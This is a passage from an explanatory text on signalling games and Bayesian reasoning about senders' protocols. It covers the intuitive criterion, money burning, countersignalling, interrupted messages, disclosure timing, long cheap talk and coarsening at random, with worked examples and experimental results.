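In the last row of the table, nobody gets a diploma, so employers can't use Bayes' rule to decide what to believe if they see one. Wolitzky (2024) explains in *Lecture 3* that the usual definition of equilibrium requires only that the receiver's response to such a message be the best one under *some* belief. This permits many equilibria that hold only because the receiver would interpret an unexpected message harshly.

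In-Koo Cho and David Kreps proposed a restriction on these beliefs in 1987, called the *intuitive criterion*. It tests an equilibrium as follows:

1. Write down what each type of sender gets in the equilibrium.
2. Choose a message that nobody sends in it, and find the most each type could get by sending it, given any response that would be sensible under some belief.
3. Rule out every type that would still get less than in the equilibrium.
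4. Suppose the receiver attributes the message only to the remaining types. If one of them would then be sure to gain by sending it, the equilibrium fails.

Cho and Kreps illustrated the criterion with a game about breakfast. A stranger is a wimp with probability 10% and surly with probability 90%. Wimps prefer quiche and surly people prefer beer. A bully sees what the stranger has for breakfast and decides whether to start a duel. The bully wants to duel only if the stranger is more likely than not to be a wimp. The stranger gets 1 point for having the preferred breakfast and 2 points for avoiding a duel.

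| Breakfast and response | Wimp's points | Surly stranger's points |
|---|---|---|
| Quiche, no duel | 3 | 2 |
| Beer, no duel | 2 | 3 |
| Quiche, duel | 1 | 0 |
| Beer, duel | 0 | 1 |

In one equilibrium, both types eat quiche, and the bully would fight a beer drinker, believing that only a wimp would order beer. But a wimp already gets 3 points with quiche and could get at most 2 with beer, so step 3 rules out a wimp as the beer drinker. The bully must conclude that a beer drinker is surly, and won't fight. A surly stranger can then get 3 points instead of 2 by ordering beer, so this equilibrium fails.

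In the other equilibrium, both types drink beer and the bully would fight anyone who ate quiche. A surly stranger already gets 3 points and could get at most 2 with quiche, so only a wimp could gain by switching. But the bully would therefore recognise a quiche eater as a wimp and fight, leaving the wimp with 1 point instead of 2, so this equilibrium passes the test. Seeing the stranger drink beer leaves the bully's probability of a wimp at 10%, while seeing quiche, which nobody eats in this equilibrium, would raise it to 100%.

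With two types of worker, the only equilibrium of Spence's game that passes the test is the separating one whose diploma requires the least education, where e* is 1. In the pooling equilibrium, by contrast, nobody has any education and everyone earns 1.5. If a worker arrives with 0.7 units of education, employers must rule out the less productive type, who could get at most 1.3 by the move. They should therefore pay this worker 2, which leaves a more productive worker with 1.65, more than the 1.5 from pooling, so the pooling equilibrium fails.

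The main objection is the Stiglitz critique, named after the economist Joseph Stiglitz. Cho and Kreps justified their criterion by imagining a speech in which the sender explains why the unexpected message should convince the receiver. In Wolitzky's summary of the critique, if players can make such speeches, the speeches and the inferences from them belong in the game. In the example, if every more productive worker got 0.7 units of education, employers would realise that workers without education were less productive and cut their pay to 1. The less productive workers would then get 0.7 units as well, since 1.3 is better than 1, and employers could no longer use the diploma to tell the two groups apart. Step 3 ruled out the less productive workers by comparing 1.3 with a wage of 1.5, which employers would no longer pay. Farrell's neologism test has a similar problem.

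Which equilibrium the criterion selects also doesn't depend on how common the types are. If 99% of workers are more productive, everyone could earn 1.99 without education. The criterion still rejects that outcome and selects the equilibrium in which the 99% buy a diploma to distinguish themselves from the other 1% and are left with 1.5.

One way to avoid the critique is to change the game so that theorists don't have to choose beliefs about unexpected messages. Wolitzky describes a 2021 approach by Tommaso Denti in which the receiver incurs a cost to observe the message. If everyone ate quiche, the bully would not incur the cost of looking, so could not single out beer drinkers for a duel, and surly strangers would order beer. When the cost of looking is small, nearly all wimps drink beer too, but a few eat quiche, which gives the bully just enough reason to look. As the cost approaches zero,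 behaviour approaches the equilibrium that the intuitive criterion selects.

### Money that was not burnt

A costly message can matter even if the sender doesn't send it. Eric van Damme (1989) and Elchanan Ben-Porath and Eddie Dekel (1992) analysed games in which a player can publicly destroy some money before play begins. The other player wants to know what this player intends to do next.

Suppose Anna and Ben must each go to the theatre or to a football match without discussing it. If they meet at the theatre, Anna gets 3 and Ben gets 1, and if they meet at the match, these payoffs are reversed. If they miss each other, both get 0. Anna can first burn 1 unit of her money while Ben watches. Each cell gives Anna's payoff, then Ben's.

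| Anna's plan | Ben: theatre either way | Ben: theatre if she burns, match if not | Ben: match if she burns, theatre if not | Ben: match either way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burn, theatre | 2, 1 | 2, 1 | −1, 0 | −1, 0 |
| Burn, match | −1, 0 | −1, 0 | 0, 3 | 0, 3 |
| Keep, theatre | 3, 1 | 0, 0 | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Keep, match | 0, 0 | 1, 3 | 0, 0 | 1, 3 |

The argument eliminates plans one after another:

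1. Anna will not burn money and then go to the match. That never gives her more than 0, and keeping the money and going to the match is at least as good whatever Ben does.
2. If Anna burns money, Ben should therefore expect her at the theatre. This eliminates his two plans that begin "match if she burns" or "match either way".
3. Anna can now get 2 for certain by burning money and going to the theatre. Keeping the money and going to the match would give her at most 1, so she will not do that.
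4. If Anna keeps her money, Ben should therefore also expect her at the theatre. He goes to the theatre either way.
5. Anna keeps her money, goes to the theatre and gets 3.

Anna gets her favourite outcome without burning any money because Ben learns from the option she did not use, as a receiver does from withheld evidence. He reasons that if she had been willing to settle for the match, she would have done better to burn the money.

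Critics doubt that people would reason this way. Peeters and Potters (1999), in *Sender-Receiver Games*, argue that it should be clear what burning money means and how it relates to the decisions that follow, especially when a player could have burned money but did not. The burning-money argument also undermines itself. By step 5, Anna never burns money, so Ben loses nothing by planning to go to the match if she does. If he has that plan, burning money no longer guarantees her 2, and step 3 fails. Ben might also take burnt money as a sign that Anna is not following the argument, and then he has no reason to trust step 1.

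*Forward induction* means reading a player's past choices as signs of what that player intends. *Forward induction and entry deterrence* (Brandts, Cabrales and Charness, 2007) tested it with two firms competing for a market that is profitable for only one. The incumbent, and then a newcomer, could each pay half of the entry cost in advance. A firm that pays and then stays out has wasted its money, so paying should show that it intends to enter. Because the newcomer makes this choice last, after seeing what the incumbent did, it should win the market.

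In sessions with 72 participants, the incumbent won the market three times as often as the newcomer. Advance payments affected whether firms entered, so players drew some information from them, but many seemed to assume that whoever moved first had the advantage. Brandts and colleagues describe the results of earlier experiments as mixed. In one, an option that a player had turned down affected play the same way whether or not the theoretical argument applied, so results that match the prediction may have a simpler explanation.

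### When the strongest senders send nothing

In Spence's example, having no diploma is bad news about the sender. Nick Feltovich, Richmond Harbaugh and Ted To showed in 2002 that it can be good news if the receiver has some other information about the sender. The strongest types may then leave out a signal that middling types send, which the paper calls *countersignalling*.

For example, suppose weak, middling and top workers have productivities of 1, 2 and 3 and are equally common. Employers also see references, which are strong for all top workers, a tenth of middling workers and no weak workers. A diploma costs a weak worker 1.2, a middling worker 0.6 and a top worker 0.4. In one equilibrium, only middling workers get the diploma, so employers pay 2 to anyone who has it. They pay workers without a diploma 3 if they have a strong reference and 1 if they don't.

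| Worker | Left with after getting a diploma | Average pay without a diploma |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.8 | 1 |
| Middling | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| Top | 1.6 | 3 |

A middling worker gets a diploma to avoid being mistaken for a weak one. A top worker can rely on a reference to prevent that mistake, and getting a diploma would suggest that the worker was only middling. A missing diploma therefore suggests a top worker if the reference is good and a weak worker if it is poor.

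In another possible equilibrium, middling and top workers both get the diploma, and employers assume that anyone with a strong reference but no diploma is middling, so they pay that applicant 2 instead of 3. An employer who sees a strong candidate skip the usual credentials therefore needs to know whether other strong candidates do the same. In an experiment by Feltovich and colleagues, participants learned to countersignal in a game where countersignaling was the only equilibrium.

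### Whether receivers' beliefs follow the theory

Jordi Brandts and Charles Holt tested the intuitive criterion in 1992 with games about education. Hideo Suehiro's Japanese review of signalling experiments, *シグナリング・ゲーム実験における均衡と均衡化* (2007), reports their results. In the games, two thirds of workers had high ability. Each worker chose whether to get an education, and an employer then offered a managerial or a routine job. Employers earned more by giving managerial jobs to high-ability workers and routine jobs to the rest.

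Two of the games each had one pooling equilibrium with education, which passes the criterion, and one without, which fails it. The games differed in their payoffs.

| | First game | Second game |
|---|---|---|
| High-ability workers who chose education in the first half | 40 of 40 | 20 of 51 |
| Low-ability workers who chose education in the first half | 5 of 24 | 11 of 21 |
| Most common outcome in the second half | Education, managerial job | No education, managerial job |
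| Passes the intuitive criterion | Yes | No |

Brandts and Holt attributed the difference to how people began playing. Workers at first seemed to choose as if they were equally likely to get either job, with or without education. This made education attractive to high-ability workers in the first game and more attractive to low-ability workers in the second. Employers responded to what they saw, and workers of the less favoured type then copied the others. Players thus settled on an equilibrium that depended on their early experience, whether or not that equilibrium passed the criterion.

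In the second game, the criterion requires employers to be certain that an educated worker has high ability. But only some of the workers who chose education did: 20 of 31 in the first half and 7 of 16 in the second. An employer who learned from these cases had good reason not to be certain. Suehiro therefore argues that the result doesn't refute the criterion, because it applies to a message that nobody sends, and these employers had seen workers send it. But real receivers often have such experience, so the result still limits how useful the criterion is for predicting their beliefs.

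Later work supports the emphasis on early experience. Brandts and Holt (1993), in *Adjustment Patterns and Equilibrium Selection in Experimental Signaling Games*, found that changing the payoffs without changing the set of equilibria altered how players adjusted. *Experience-weighted attraction learning in sender-receiver signaling games* (2000) reanalysed their data and found that their account predicted which way players switched strategies but not how quickly. In *Equilibrium dominance in experimental financial markets*, firms could burn money to show investors that they were valuable. The reasoning behind the intuitive criterion often predicted poorly when another equilibrium was better for everyone, and investors based their bids mainly on past experience.

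Banks, Camerer and Porter (1990), in *An Experimental Analysis of Nash Refinements in Signaling Games*, compared a series of tests, each stricter than the one before. Senders had one of two equally likely types and chose among three messages. Each of six games had two pooling equilibria, only one of which passed the test in question. Participants usually played a game for ten rounds with changing partners. The table shows the outcomes in rounds 6 to 10.

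| Test | Equilibrium that passes | Equilibrium that fails | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receiver's response is best under some belief | 73% | 22% | 5% |
| Intuitive criterion | 68% | 3% | 29% |
| Divinity | 43% | 10% | 47% |
| Universal divinity | 37% | 32% | 31% |
| Never a weak best response | 20% | 43% | 37% |
| Stability | 56% | 6% | 38% |

In the game used to study the intuitive criterion, play of the equilibrium that passes it rose from 53% in the first five rounds to 68% in the next five. In the game used to study divinity, both equilibria pass the intuitive criterion, but together they account for only 53% of outcomes. Banks and colleagues conclude that no test predicted well in every game.

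The 68% is also weaker evidence about beliefs than it seems. The equilibrium that fails the criterion survives only if receivers would answer a certain message with a response that makes sense when they think the first type is more than twice as likely as the second. In the later rounds, only 2 of the 65 receivers who got this message chose that response. The other 63 chose the response that the criterion predicts, but this was also the best response for someone who still thought the two types were equally likely. These receivers may have reasoned about which type could gain from the message or drawn no inference from it.

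Receivers could have learned something from the messages in this game, even though both types send the same message in each equilibrium. In the later rounds, 90% of second-type senders but only 50% of first-type senders sent the message just described, so it raised the probability that the sender was the second type from 50% to 64%. A message that belonged to neither equilibrium was more informative. The first type sent it 32% of the time and the second type 2% of the time, so a receiver who knew these frequencies would have been 94% sure that it came from the first type.

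## Messages that break off before the end

Judy Benjamin's radio fails partway through a message, just after the duty officer states the odds within Red territory. Grove and Halpern note that she might learn something from the fact that the odds came first. If the officer could have said other things, she might reason that this was the most important fact headquarters had. But that follows only if headquarters puts its most important facts first. An officer who gives background first and warnings last could have opened with the same words.

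To use a fragment as evidence, a receiver needs its probability in each state. Let f be the words that arrive before the break. Then

P(f | s) = Σ P(m | s) × c(f | m, s)

where the sum runs over all the full messages m that begin with f. The first factor is the sender's protocol, which now includes the order of reporting. The second is the *cut-off rule*, the probability that the message stops just after f, given the state and the full message intended. Bayes' rule then works as it does for a complete message.

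Suppose a soldier is equally likely to be in Red or Blue territory, and headquarters knows her location half the time. If headquarters knows she is in Red, it opens its message with a warning. Otherwise it opens with a routine remark. In 400 transmissions, she is in Red 200 times, and headquarters opens with the warning in 100 of these. It opens with the routine remark in the other 100 and in all 200 Blue cases. Hearing the routine remark first therefore raises the probability that she is in Blue from 1/2 to 200/300, or 2/3.

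Now suppose the radio fails after the opening in 20% of transmissions to Red and 10% of those to Blue, perhaps because the enemy jams signals on its own ground. The soldier hears the routine remark followed by static in 20 Red cases and 20 Blue ones, so the failure brings the probability of Blue back down to 1/2. The table gives the probability of Blue after a routine remark and a break, and includes the case of an officer who always opens with the remark and saves any warning for the end.

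| Order of reporting | Failure equally likely in Red and Blue | Failure twice as likely in Red |
|---|---|---|
| Warning first | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Warning last | 1/2 | 1/3 |

The cut-off rule can matter even if the soldier's location doesn't directly affect the radio. Suppose warnings come last, and the officer has to switch to a weaker encrypted channel to give one. If a break is three times as likely when a warning was about to follow, the probability of Blue after the break is again 1/3.

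### When the receiver can ignore the interruption

If the chance of a break at a given point is the same in every state and for every message that begins with f, it cancels out of Bayes' rule. The receiver can then update as if they had learned only that the message began with f. A call that ends when a prepaid phone card runs out after three minutes usually meets this condition, but one that ends when someone enters the speaker's room may not.

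Statisticians face the same problem in survival analysis, the study of the time until an event such as death. Some patients leave a trial before it ends, so the record of their survival breaks off. Suppose that 20 of 100 patients die in the first year, 40 leave at the end of it, and 10 of the remaining 40 die in the second year. If those who left had the same prospects as those who stayed, which statisticians call *independent censoring*, the chance of surviving the second year is 75% and the chance of surviving both years is 0.8 × 0.75 = 60%. If patients left because they were getting worse, and half of those who left died in the second year, the trial's records would be the same, but only 50 of the original 100 would have survived.

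When a message is interrupted, the receiver can't treat the missing words as omissions, even if the interruption has nothing to do with the state. A seller who hangs up after praising a car's engine may have decided not to mention the brakes, but if the seller's phone battery died at that point, the seller may have been about to mention them.

The receiver also has to know that there was an interruption. Suppose a lorry driver asks whether a bridge is safe, and the true answer is equally likely to be "the bridge is safe" or "the bridge is safe for cars but not for lorries". The line has a 10% chance of going dead after the word "safe". A driver who hears "the bridge is safe" and then silence can't tell whether the message was finished or cut off. The driver would hear this with probability 1 if lorries can cross and 0.1 if they can't, so the probability that the bridge will hold a lorry is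 1/1.1, or 91%. If speakers always finish by saying "out", hearing "the bridge is safe, out" makes the driver certain that lorries can cross, while "the bridge is safe" followed by silence leaves the probability at 1/2.

### Listeners who act on half a phrase

A listener who starts interpreting a sentence before it ends has only a fragment to work with. Sedivy, Tanenhaus and colleagues (1999), in *Achieving incremental semantic interpretation through contextual representation*, tracked people's eye movements to find out how they interpret an adjective before they hear the noun. In one experiment, the objects on the table included a pink comb, a yellow comb and a yellow bowl. Listeners heard "Touch the pink comb. Now touch the yellow", followed by either "comb" or "bowl".

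When the noun was "comb", listeners looked at the correct object about 275 milliseconds after the noun began. When it was "bowl", they took about 450 milliseconds. Planning an eye movement takes roughly 200 milliseconds, so they must often have chosen the comb before hearing much of the noun. As with Grodner and Sedivy's tall cup, a speaker needs the adjective to identify the comb but not the only bowl. In this experiment, though, the sentence was equally likely to end either way, so the adjective was not evidence for the comb. Listeners seem to have applied a protocol they had learned from ordinary speech.

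The first instruction may have drawn attention to combs in general. A second experiment with 24 people avoided this by testing the first instruction for each display, such as "Pick up the tall glass". The display contained the glass, a taller pitcher, an unrelated object, and either a short glass or another unrelated object. The short glass had the largest effect when most people would simply call the target "a glass".

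| Target most people would not call "tall" | With a short glass | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Average time from the start of the noun to a look at the target | 554 ms | 690 ms |
| Trials with a look at the pitcher | 16% | 52% |

Ryskin, Kurumada and Brown-Schmidt (2019) caution that this result leaves unclear how far listeners were reasoning about the speaker's intentions, since listeners might simply associate adjectives with pairs of similar objects. The effect disappeared when Grodner and Sedivy used an unreliable speaker, which counts against this simpler explanation. *A model of rational interlocutors* (2026) describes further evidence from a study in which one speaker had left out adjectives that listeners needed. When listeners later heard instructions such as "click on the green bottle" when there were two green bottles, they attributed them to that speaker. They had learned how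 informative the speaker was, since someone who just habitually left out adjectives would not have said "green".

In *An Incremental Iterated Response Model of Pragmatics*, Cohn-Gordon, Goodman and Potts (2018) apply the steps of the Rational Speech Acts model one word at a time to calculate what a listener should infer from each word. How well a fragment fits an object depends on how many of its possible continuations are true of that object. Suppose a tall cup, a short cup, a tall pitcher and a key are on the table, and the possible descriptions are "tall cup", "short cup", "tall pitcher", "cup", "pitcher" and "key".

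1. A literal listener who hears "tall" gives the tall cup and the pitcher a probability of 1/2 each. "Cup" would also leave two candidates, while "pitcher" would leave one.
2. A speaker who means the tall cup therefore finds "tall" and "cup" equally useful as first words and says "tall" half the time. A speaker who means the pitcher finds "pitcher" twice as useful as "tall" and says "tall" a third of the time.
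3. A pragmatic listener who hears "tall" gives the cup a probability of (1/2) / (1/2 + 1/3) = 0.6 and the pitcher 0.4.

If an unrelated object replaces the short cup, "cup" alone identifies the tall cup. Both speakers then say "tall" a third of the time, so hearing "tall" leaves the listener with even odds. The model thus reproduces the direction of the eye-tracking result, although the figures depend on the list of descriptions.

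Grammar partly determines the order in which speakers give information. English speakers often say "the red dress" when there is only one dress, while Spanish speakers, who put the adjective after the noun, are less likely to add the colour. Cohn-Gordon and colleagues model a choice between a red dress and a blue hat in which each word takes the speaker some effort. An English speaker who chooses word by word is equally likely to start with "red" or "dress", since either identifies the dress, but must add a noun after "red", and so says "red dress" half the time. A Spanish speaker can stop after "vestido", and says "vestido rojo" only 27% of the time. If the line drops after one word, a receiver may therefore know only the colour in English, but will know the type of garment in Spanish.

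In *Production Expectations Modulate Contrastive Inference* (2020), Kreiss and Degen measured how often speakers use colour words instead of deriving this from a model. In their hypothetical example, there is a yellow banana and one other yellow object, and the listener has heard "click on the yellow". They treat the probability of "the yellow" as the sum of the probabilities of all the phrases that begin with those words.

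| Other yellow object | Is there also an orange banana? | Chance that a speaker says "yellow" for the banana | Chance for the other object | Posterior of the banana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corncob | No | 0.1 | 0.1 | 50% |
| Corncob | Yes | 0.9 | 0.1 | 90% |
| Strawberry | Yes | 0.9 | 0.6 | 60% |

The last row differs because speakers tend to mention an unusual colour even when they don't need to, so "yellow" is weaker evidence for the banana when the alternative is a yellow strawberry.

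Kreiss and Degen had pairs of people play a game in which one described an object to the other, and recorded how often the descriptions from 112 pairs included the colour. They then showed 211 other people instructions that appeared in stages and asked them to choose an object at each stage. After the colour word, their choices followed the predicted pattern. The preference for the object with a differently coloured partner disappeared when that object had its usual colour and the competitor had an unusual one. Participants could ignore the rule that determined where the sentence was cut off, because the experimenters always stopped it at the same points.

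The predictions and choices correlated at 0.91 across the conditions. This is better evidence that listeners reason about speakers than the high correlation in Frank and Goodman's experiment, which partly reflected literal meanings and priors. Here the colour word fitted both objects, and choices before it appeared were close to chance, so a listener who ignored the speaker should have chosen each object about equally often. But the predictions were too extreme. Kreiss and Degen suggest that people tended to stick with the object they had chosen before seeing the colour word, and report that a later version without that first choice supports this.

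### Pauses and response times

The time a sender takes to reply can also be part of the message. Suppose someone asks a colleague whether they like a draft, and thinks it equally likely that the colleague does or doesn't. A colleague who likes it always says "yes", and does so within a second 80% of the time. A colleague who dislikes it says "yes" out of politeness half the time, and replies within a second only 20% of the time, whichever answer they give.

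| What the writer observes | Probability if the colleague likes the draft | Probability if not | Posterior that the colleague likes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes", ignoring the timing | 1 | 0.5 | 67% |
| "Yes" within a second | 0.8 | 0.1 | 89% |
| No answer after a second | 0.2 | 0.8 | 20% |
| "Yes" after more than a second | 0.2 | 0.4 | 33% |

A slow "yes" is bad news overall. The pause reduces the probability from 50% to 20%, and the "yes" then raises it only to 33%. A writer who ignored the timing would put it at about 67%.

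If the colleague thinks for several seconds before answering any question, or a poor connection delays every reply, a pause is not evidence. The writer therefore needs to know how quickly this colleague usually answers. The colleague may also realise that pauses are revealing and learn to say "yes" at once. If everyone who says "yes" does so quickly, a quick "yes" leaves the probability at 67%, the same as if the writer ignored the timing.

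### Choosing when to disclose

A sender with verifiable evidence may also choose when to show it. In *Not only what but also when*, Guttman, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2014) study a manager who may learn two facts about a firm, such as its results at home and abroad. At each of two dates, the manager has a fixed chance of learning any fact not yet known. The manager can prove a fact but not ignorance, and investors can't see when the manager learned it. The manager wants the share price to be high at both dates.

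Suppose that only the home results have come out by the end. In the 2012 working version, Guttman and colleagues prove that, in the equilibria they consider, the final price is at least as high if the manager disclosed those results late as if the manager disclosed them early. In one type of equilibrium, late disclosure leads to a strictly higher price when the disclosed fact is good enough. Investors might be expected to reward early disclosure instead, since a manager who discloses early seems less likely to be hiding something.

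A simplified example shows the reason. Excellent home results lead investors to expect fairly good foreign ones. Foreign results score between 0 and 1, with every score equally likely, and a manager has a 1/2 chance of learning each fact at each date. The example also assumes that a manager who knows only the foreign results at the first date discloses them if they score above 0.2.

Suppose 1,000 managers disclose excellent home results at the first date. By the end, 750 of them also know their foreign results, and the 250 of these with foreign scores below 1/3 hide them. These hidden scores average 1/6. The remaining 250 managers don't know their foreign results, which average 1/2. Investors who see no foreign results should therefore expect a score of 1/3, the average across the two groups.

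Of 1,000 managers who learn the home results only at the second date, 500 already knew the foreign results at the first date, and the 400 of them with foreign scores above 0.2 disclosed them then. Investors who see only home results at the second date can therefore rule out these 400. That leaves 100 managers hiding scores below 0.2, about 86 who have just learned scores below 0.344 and are hiding them, and 250 who don't know their foreign results. The average foreign score among the remaining managers is now 0.344 instead of 0.333.

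The difference comes from managers who knew at the first date that the foreign results scored between 0.2 and 1/3. Those who also had excellent home results could disclose those and stay silent about the foreign ones. Those who had nothing better to show disclosed the foreign results at once, so they are not among the late disclosers who stay silent about foreign results. Since these scores are below the average for silent managers, removing them raises the average.

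Investors also become more suspicious as time passes. After an early disclosure of home results, they should expect a foreign score of 0.414 at the end of the first date, the same value buyers expected from silent sellers when half of all sellers were informed. The expected score falls to 0.333 by the end of the second date, when more of the silent managers have had a chance to learn the score.

A manager who waits gives up a higher price at the first date. Guttman and colleagues find that managers disclose more readily at that date if they care more about the immediate price, for example because the firm is about to issue shares or may be taken over. The theorem compares only the final prices, so it does not imply that waiting is always better.

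### Conversations in several rounds

Delay can also help when both sides speak. In *Long Persuasion Games*, Forges and a co-author give an example in which, whatever the expert knows, the expert does better by delaying proof than in any equilibrium of the game where only the expert communicates. In *Long Cheap Talk*, Aumann and Hart (2003) characterise what two people can achieve through extended cheap talk when one is better informed. A long conversation can achieve more than a single message, even if only one side has private information.

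One way it can do so is by including a deliberate risk of breaking off. Chen, Goltsman and colleagues (2017), in *Straight Talk*, describe an equilibrium of this type that Vijay Krishna and John Morgan published in 2004. Take the government department that needs anything from nothing to £12 million, but suppose it now wants £3 million more than it needs. With this bias, a single message conveys nothing, and the minister grants £6 million. Two rounds of talk can do better:

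1. The department says whether its need is "ordinary", meaning between £1 million and about £11.6 million, or "unusual".
2. If it says "ordinary", the conversation ends and the minister grants £6.3 million.
3. If it says "unusual", a lottery ends the conversation with a probability of about 58%. The minister then knows only that the need is very low or very high, and grants £3.9 million.
4. If the lottery lets them continue, the department says whether its need is low or high, and the minister grants £0.5 million or £11.8 million.

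Both sides run the lottery together so that neither can change the odds alone. For instance, each could name a random number from 1 to 100 at the same moment, and the last two digits of the sum would decide whether to stop.

A department that needs exactly £1 million wants £4 million. If it says "ordinary", it gets £2.3 million more than it wants. If it says "unusual", it has a 58% chance of getting almost exactly what it wants and a 42% chance of getting £3.5 million less. With squared losses, the two answers are equally good for the department. Without this lottery, an honest answer would get it only £0.5 million, so it would rather claim an ordinary need. The chance that the conversation will end early therefore makes the department willing to admit that its need is low. The minister's average loss is about 16% lower than with no information.

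When the lottery stops the conversation, the minister can ignore the interruption, because the lottery doesn't depend on the department's need. But the minister has to know the order of reporting to realise that "unusual" could still mean either extreme.

In the standard model with a uniform state, a single round of talk can convey information only if the sender's bias is below 25% of the range. Krishna and Morgan's two rounds raise that limit to about 35%. Chen and colleagues prove that for biases between 12.5% and 35%, the best equilibrium in a class that includes Krishna and Morgan's improves with every added round. They acknowledge that most economists consider long cheap talk "admirable, but knife-edge". Both sides must agree on the boundaries and the odds of stopping, so a receiver would need good reason to think a real sender was following such a protocol.

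Ivanov (2015), in *Dynamic Information Revelation in Cheap Talk*, considers a sender who is still learning during the conversation. In one application, the military wants a larger budget for a weapon than Congress would choose, and the weapon is worth more if it works at higher temperatures. Congress has the military test it at successively lower temperatures and report each result, which only the military sees. Once the weapon works, the military gains nothing by hiding the success, because later reports could bring only smaller budgets. After a failure, it knows only that the weapon's temperature limit is lower. Falsely claiming success would probably bring a larger budget than even the military wants, so it prefers to keep testing. Congress can therefore learn the limits of the best weapons quite precisely, whereas a single cheap-talk message is least precise about those weapons.

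## What to do when the protocol is unknown

Most real receivers know much less about the sender than the receivers in the models so far. Before trying to work out the sender's protocol, a receiver can check whether it matters, because under some protocols a face-value update gives the same result as the full model.

### When a face-value update is safe

Statisticians call the condition for this *coarsening at random*. A truthful sender must be equally likely to send the message in every state that the message leaves possible:

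P(m | s) = P(m | t) for all states s and t in which m is true

States with a prior of zero don't count. The likelihood ratio between any two remaining states is then 1, so the message does nothing except rule states out. Grünwald and Halpern's *Updating Probabilities* lists three other conditions that are equivalent to this one:

- The face-value posterior equals the posterior from the full model.
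- For a receiver who already knows that m is true, the fact that the sender sent it is no further evidence about the state.
- In each state where m is true, the sender sends it with the same probability as on average across all such states.

The condition always holds if exactly one of the sender's possible messages is true in each state. Suppose a questionnaire asks people which decade they were born in. Someone born in 1953 and someone born in 1958 both have to tick the 1950s, so the tick has probability 1 in both cases. *Updating Probabilities* proves that no other arrangement of messages guarantees the condition for every prior and protocol.

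As in the three prisoners puzzle, the condition can't hold for both of two overlapping messages unless the receiver was already certain whether the state lies in the overlap. With three overlapping messages, it can hold for all of them. Suppose a host opens a door with a goat before the contestant has picked a door, so he can open either of the two doors with goats. A face-value update is correct for all three doors if and only if he always chooses between those two with equal probability.

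A sender who chooses a question without regard to the state and then answers it truthfully always satisfies the condition. The random Monty Hall host does this by picking door 2 or door 3 at random and showing whether the car is there. The host who opens a door before the contestant's pick never shows a car, but he can follow a similar process. He picks any of the three doors at random, looks behind it in private, and starts again if he finds the car. *Updating Probabilities* proves that a process of this kind can produce every protocol that satisfies the condition, provided the chance of starting again is the same in every state.

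In the Monty Hall problem, the player has chosen door 1. If the host picks at random from all three doors and starts again whenever he picks the one with the car, his chance of starting again is 1/3 wherever the car is. The player can then update only on the fact that the car isn't behind the opened door. The standard host picks only from doors 2 and 3. He has to start again half the time if the car is behind one of them, and never if it is behind door 1, so the same update gives the wrong probabilities.

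A receiver can't tell from a record of messages alone whether coarsening at random holds. Richard Gill, Mark van der Laan and James Robins proved in 1997 that any set of message frequencies could have come from a protocol that satisfies it. Suppose a host opens door 2 in half of the games and door 3 in the other half, always after the contestant picks door 1. These frequencies could arise under coarsening at random if the car were never behind door 1. The contestant can reject that explanation only if they know that the car is behind door 1 in a third of games.

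Often the receiver does not know the protocol. In the earlier example of a survival trial, the records were the same whether patients left because they were getting worse or for some other reason, so the researchers would have to trace some of those who left to find out why.

### Averaging over the possible protocols

An essay in Phenomenal World describes a message with a very unclear protocol. Someone tosses a fair coin, looks at it and says with a slight grin, "You might want to think about heads." The speaker may be giving a hint, playing a trick, or expecting the listener to suspect a trick.

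One option is to give each possible protocol a prior probability. Suppose a fair coin is tossed, and the listener thinks the speaker is helpful and names the correct side with probability h, and otherwise names the wrong side. The speaker then says "heads" with probability h if the coin landed heads and 1 − h if it landed tails, so after hearing "heads" the listener's probability of heads is h. A listener who thinks both kinds of speaker are equally likely stays at 1/2.

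The receiver should average the probability of the message over the possible protocols before applying Bayes' rule. Suppose a host must reveal a goat and opens door 3 with probability q when he has a choice. After he opens door 3, staying wins with probability q/(1 + q). If every value of q is equally likely, the contestant replaces q with its average of 1/2 and gets 1/3. Averaging q/(1 + q) instead would give about 0.31, which is too low because it still weights every value of q equally after door 3 is opened, when the host is more likely to be one who prefers door 3.

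The same method works when the possible hosts behave very differently. Suppose the contestant thinks the host is equally likely to be the standard one or one who offers a switch only after a correct pick. The standard host makes an offer in every game and the other host in a third of games, so an offer raises the probability of the standard host to 3/4. Staying then wins with probability 3/4 × 1/3 + 1/4 × 1 = 1/2.

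Even a small doubt about the protocol can greatly weaken a message. Zack Davis's 2019 essay *Heads I Win, Tails?—Never Heard of Her* imagines a coin that lands heads 99% of the time. In 10,000 tosses, it still gives a selective reporter about 100 tails to report. Suppose a receiver wants to know whether a coin favours heads or tails by 99 to 1, and receives a report of ten tosses, all tails. If the reporter chose those tosses in advance, the likelihood ratio is 99¹⁰, or nearly 10²⁰. If there is a 1% chance that the reporter instead searched 10,000 tosses for ten tails, the report has a probability of about 0.01 with the heads coin and 0.91 with the tails coin. The ratio falls to about 90, and a report of twenty tails instead of ten would not increase it.

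The main weakness of averaging is that the answer depends on the prior over protocols. Two listeners who read the speaker's grin differently can both follow Bayes' rule and reach opposite conclusions about the coin. Shafer's objection also applies, since receivers often have no probabilities for the possible protocols.

### Reporting a range

A receiver can instead calculate the posterior under every protocol that seems possible and report the whole range. Gert de Cooman and Marco Zaffalon developed this approach in 2004, assuming nothing about how the sender chooses among true messages.

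If a Monty Hall host must reveal a goat, q can be anything from 0 to 1, so staying wins with a probability between 0 and 1/2. Switching is never worse, so the contestant can decide without knowing q. If the host may decline to open a door, staying can win with any probability from 0 to 1. It always wins if he opens a door only after a correct pick, and always loses if he opens one only after a wrong pick. This range gives the contestant no reason to prefer either choice.

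The usual complaint about this approach is that the ranges can be too wide to use. Learning more can even make a belief vaguer. Art, one of the three prisoners, begins with a probability of exactly 1/3 that he will die. Whether the guard names Bob or Carl, the range becomes 0 to 1/2, so Art knows in advance that the answer will make his belief less definite. De Cooman and Zaffalon accept such results as the consequence of knowing nothing about the protocol.

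Partial knowledge of the protocol can narrow the range of possible probabilities. If the contestant is sure that q lies between 0.3 and 0.7, staying wins with a probability between 0.23 and 0.41. If the host may decline to open a door, the contestant might know only that a wrong pick leads to an offer to switch at least 60% as often as a correct one. If the host also chooses at random between two goats, staying wins at most about 45% of the time, so the contestant should switch. A rough limit like this may be easier to defend than a full prior over protocols.

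### Preparing for the worst case

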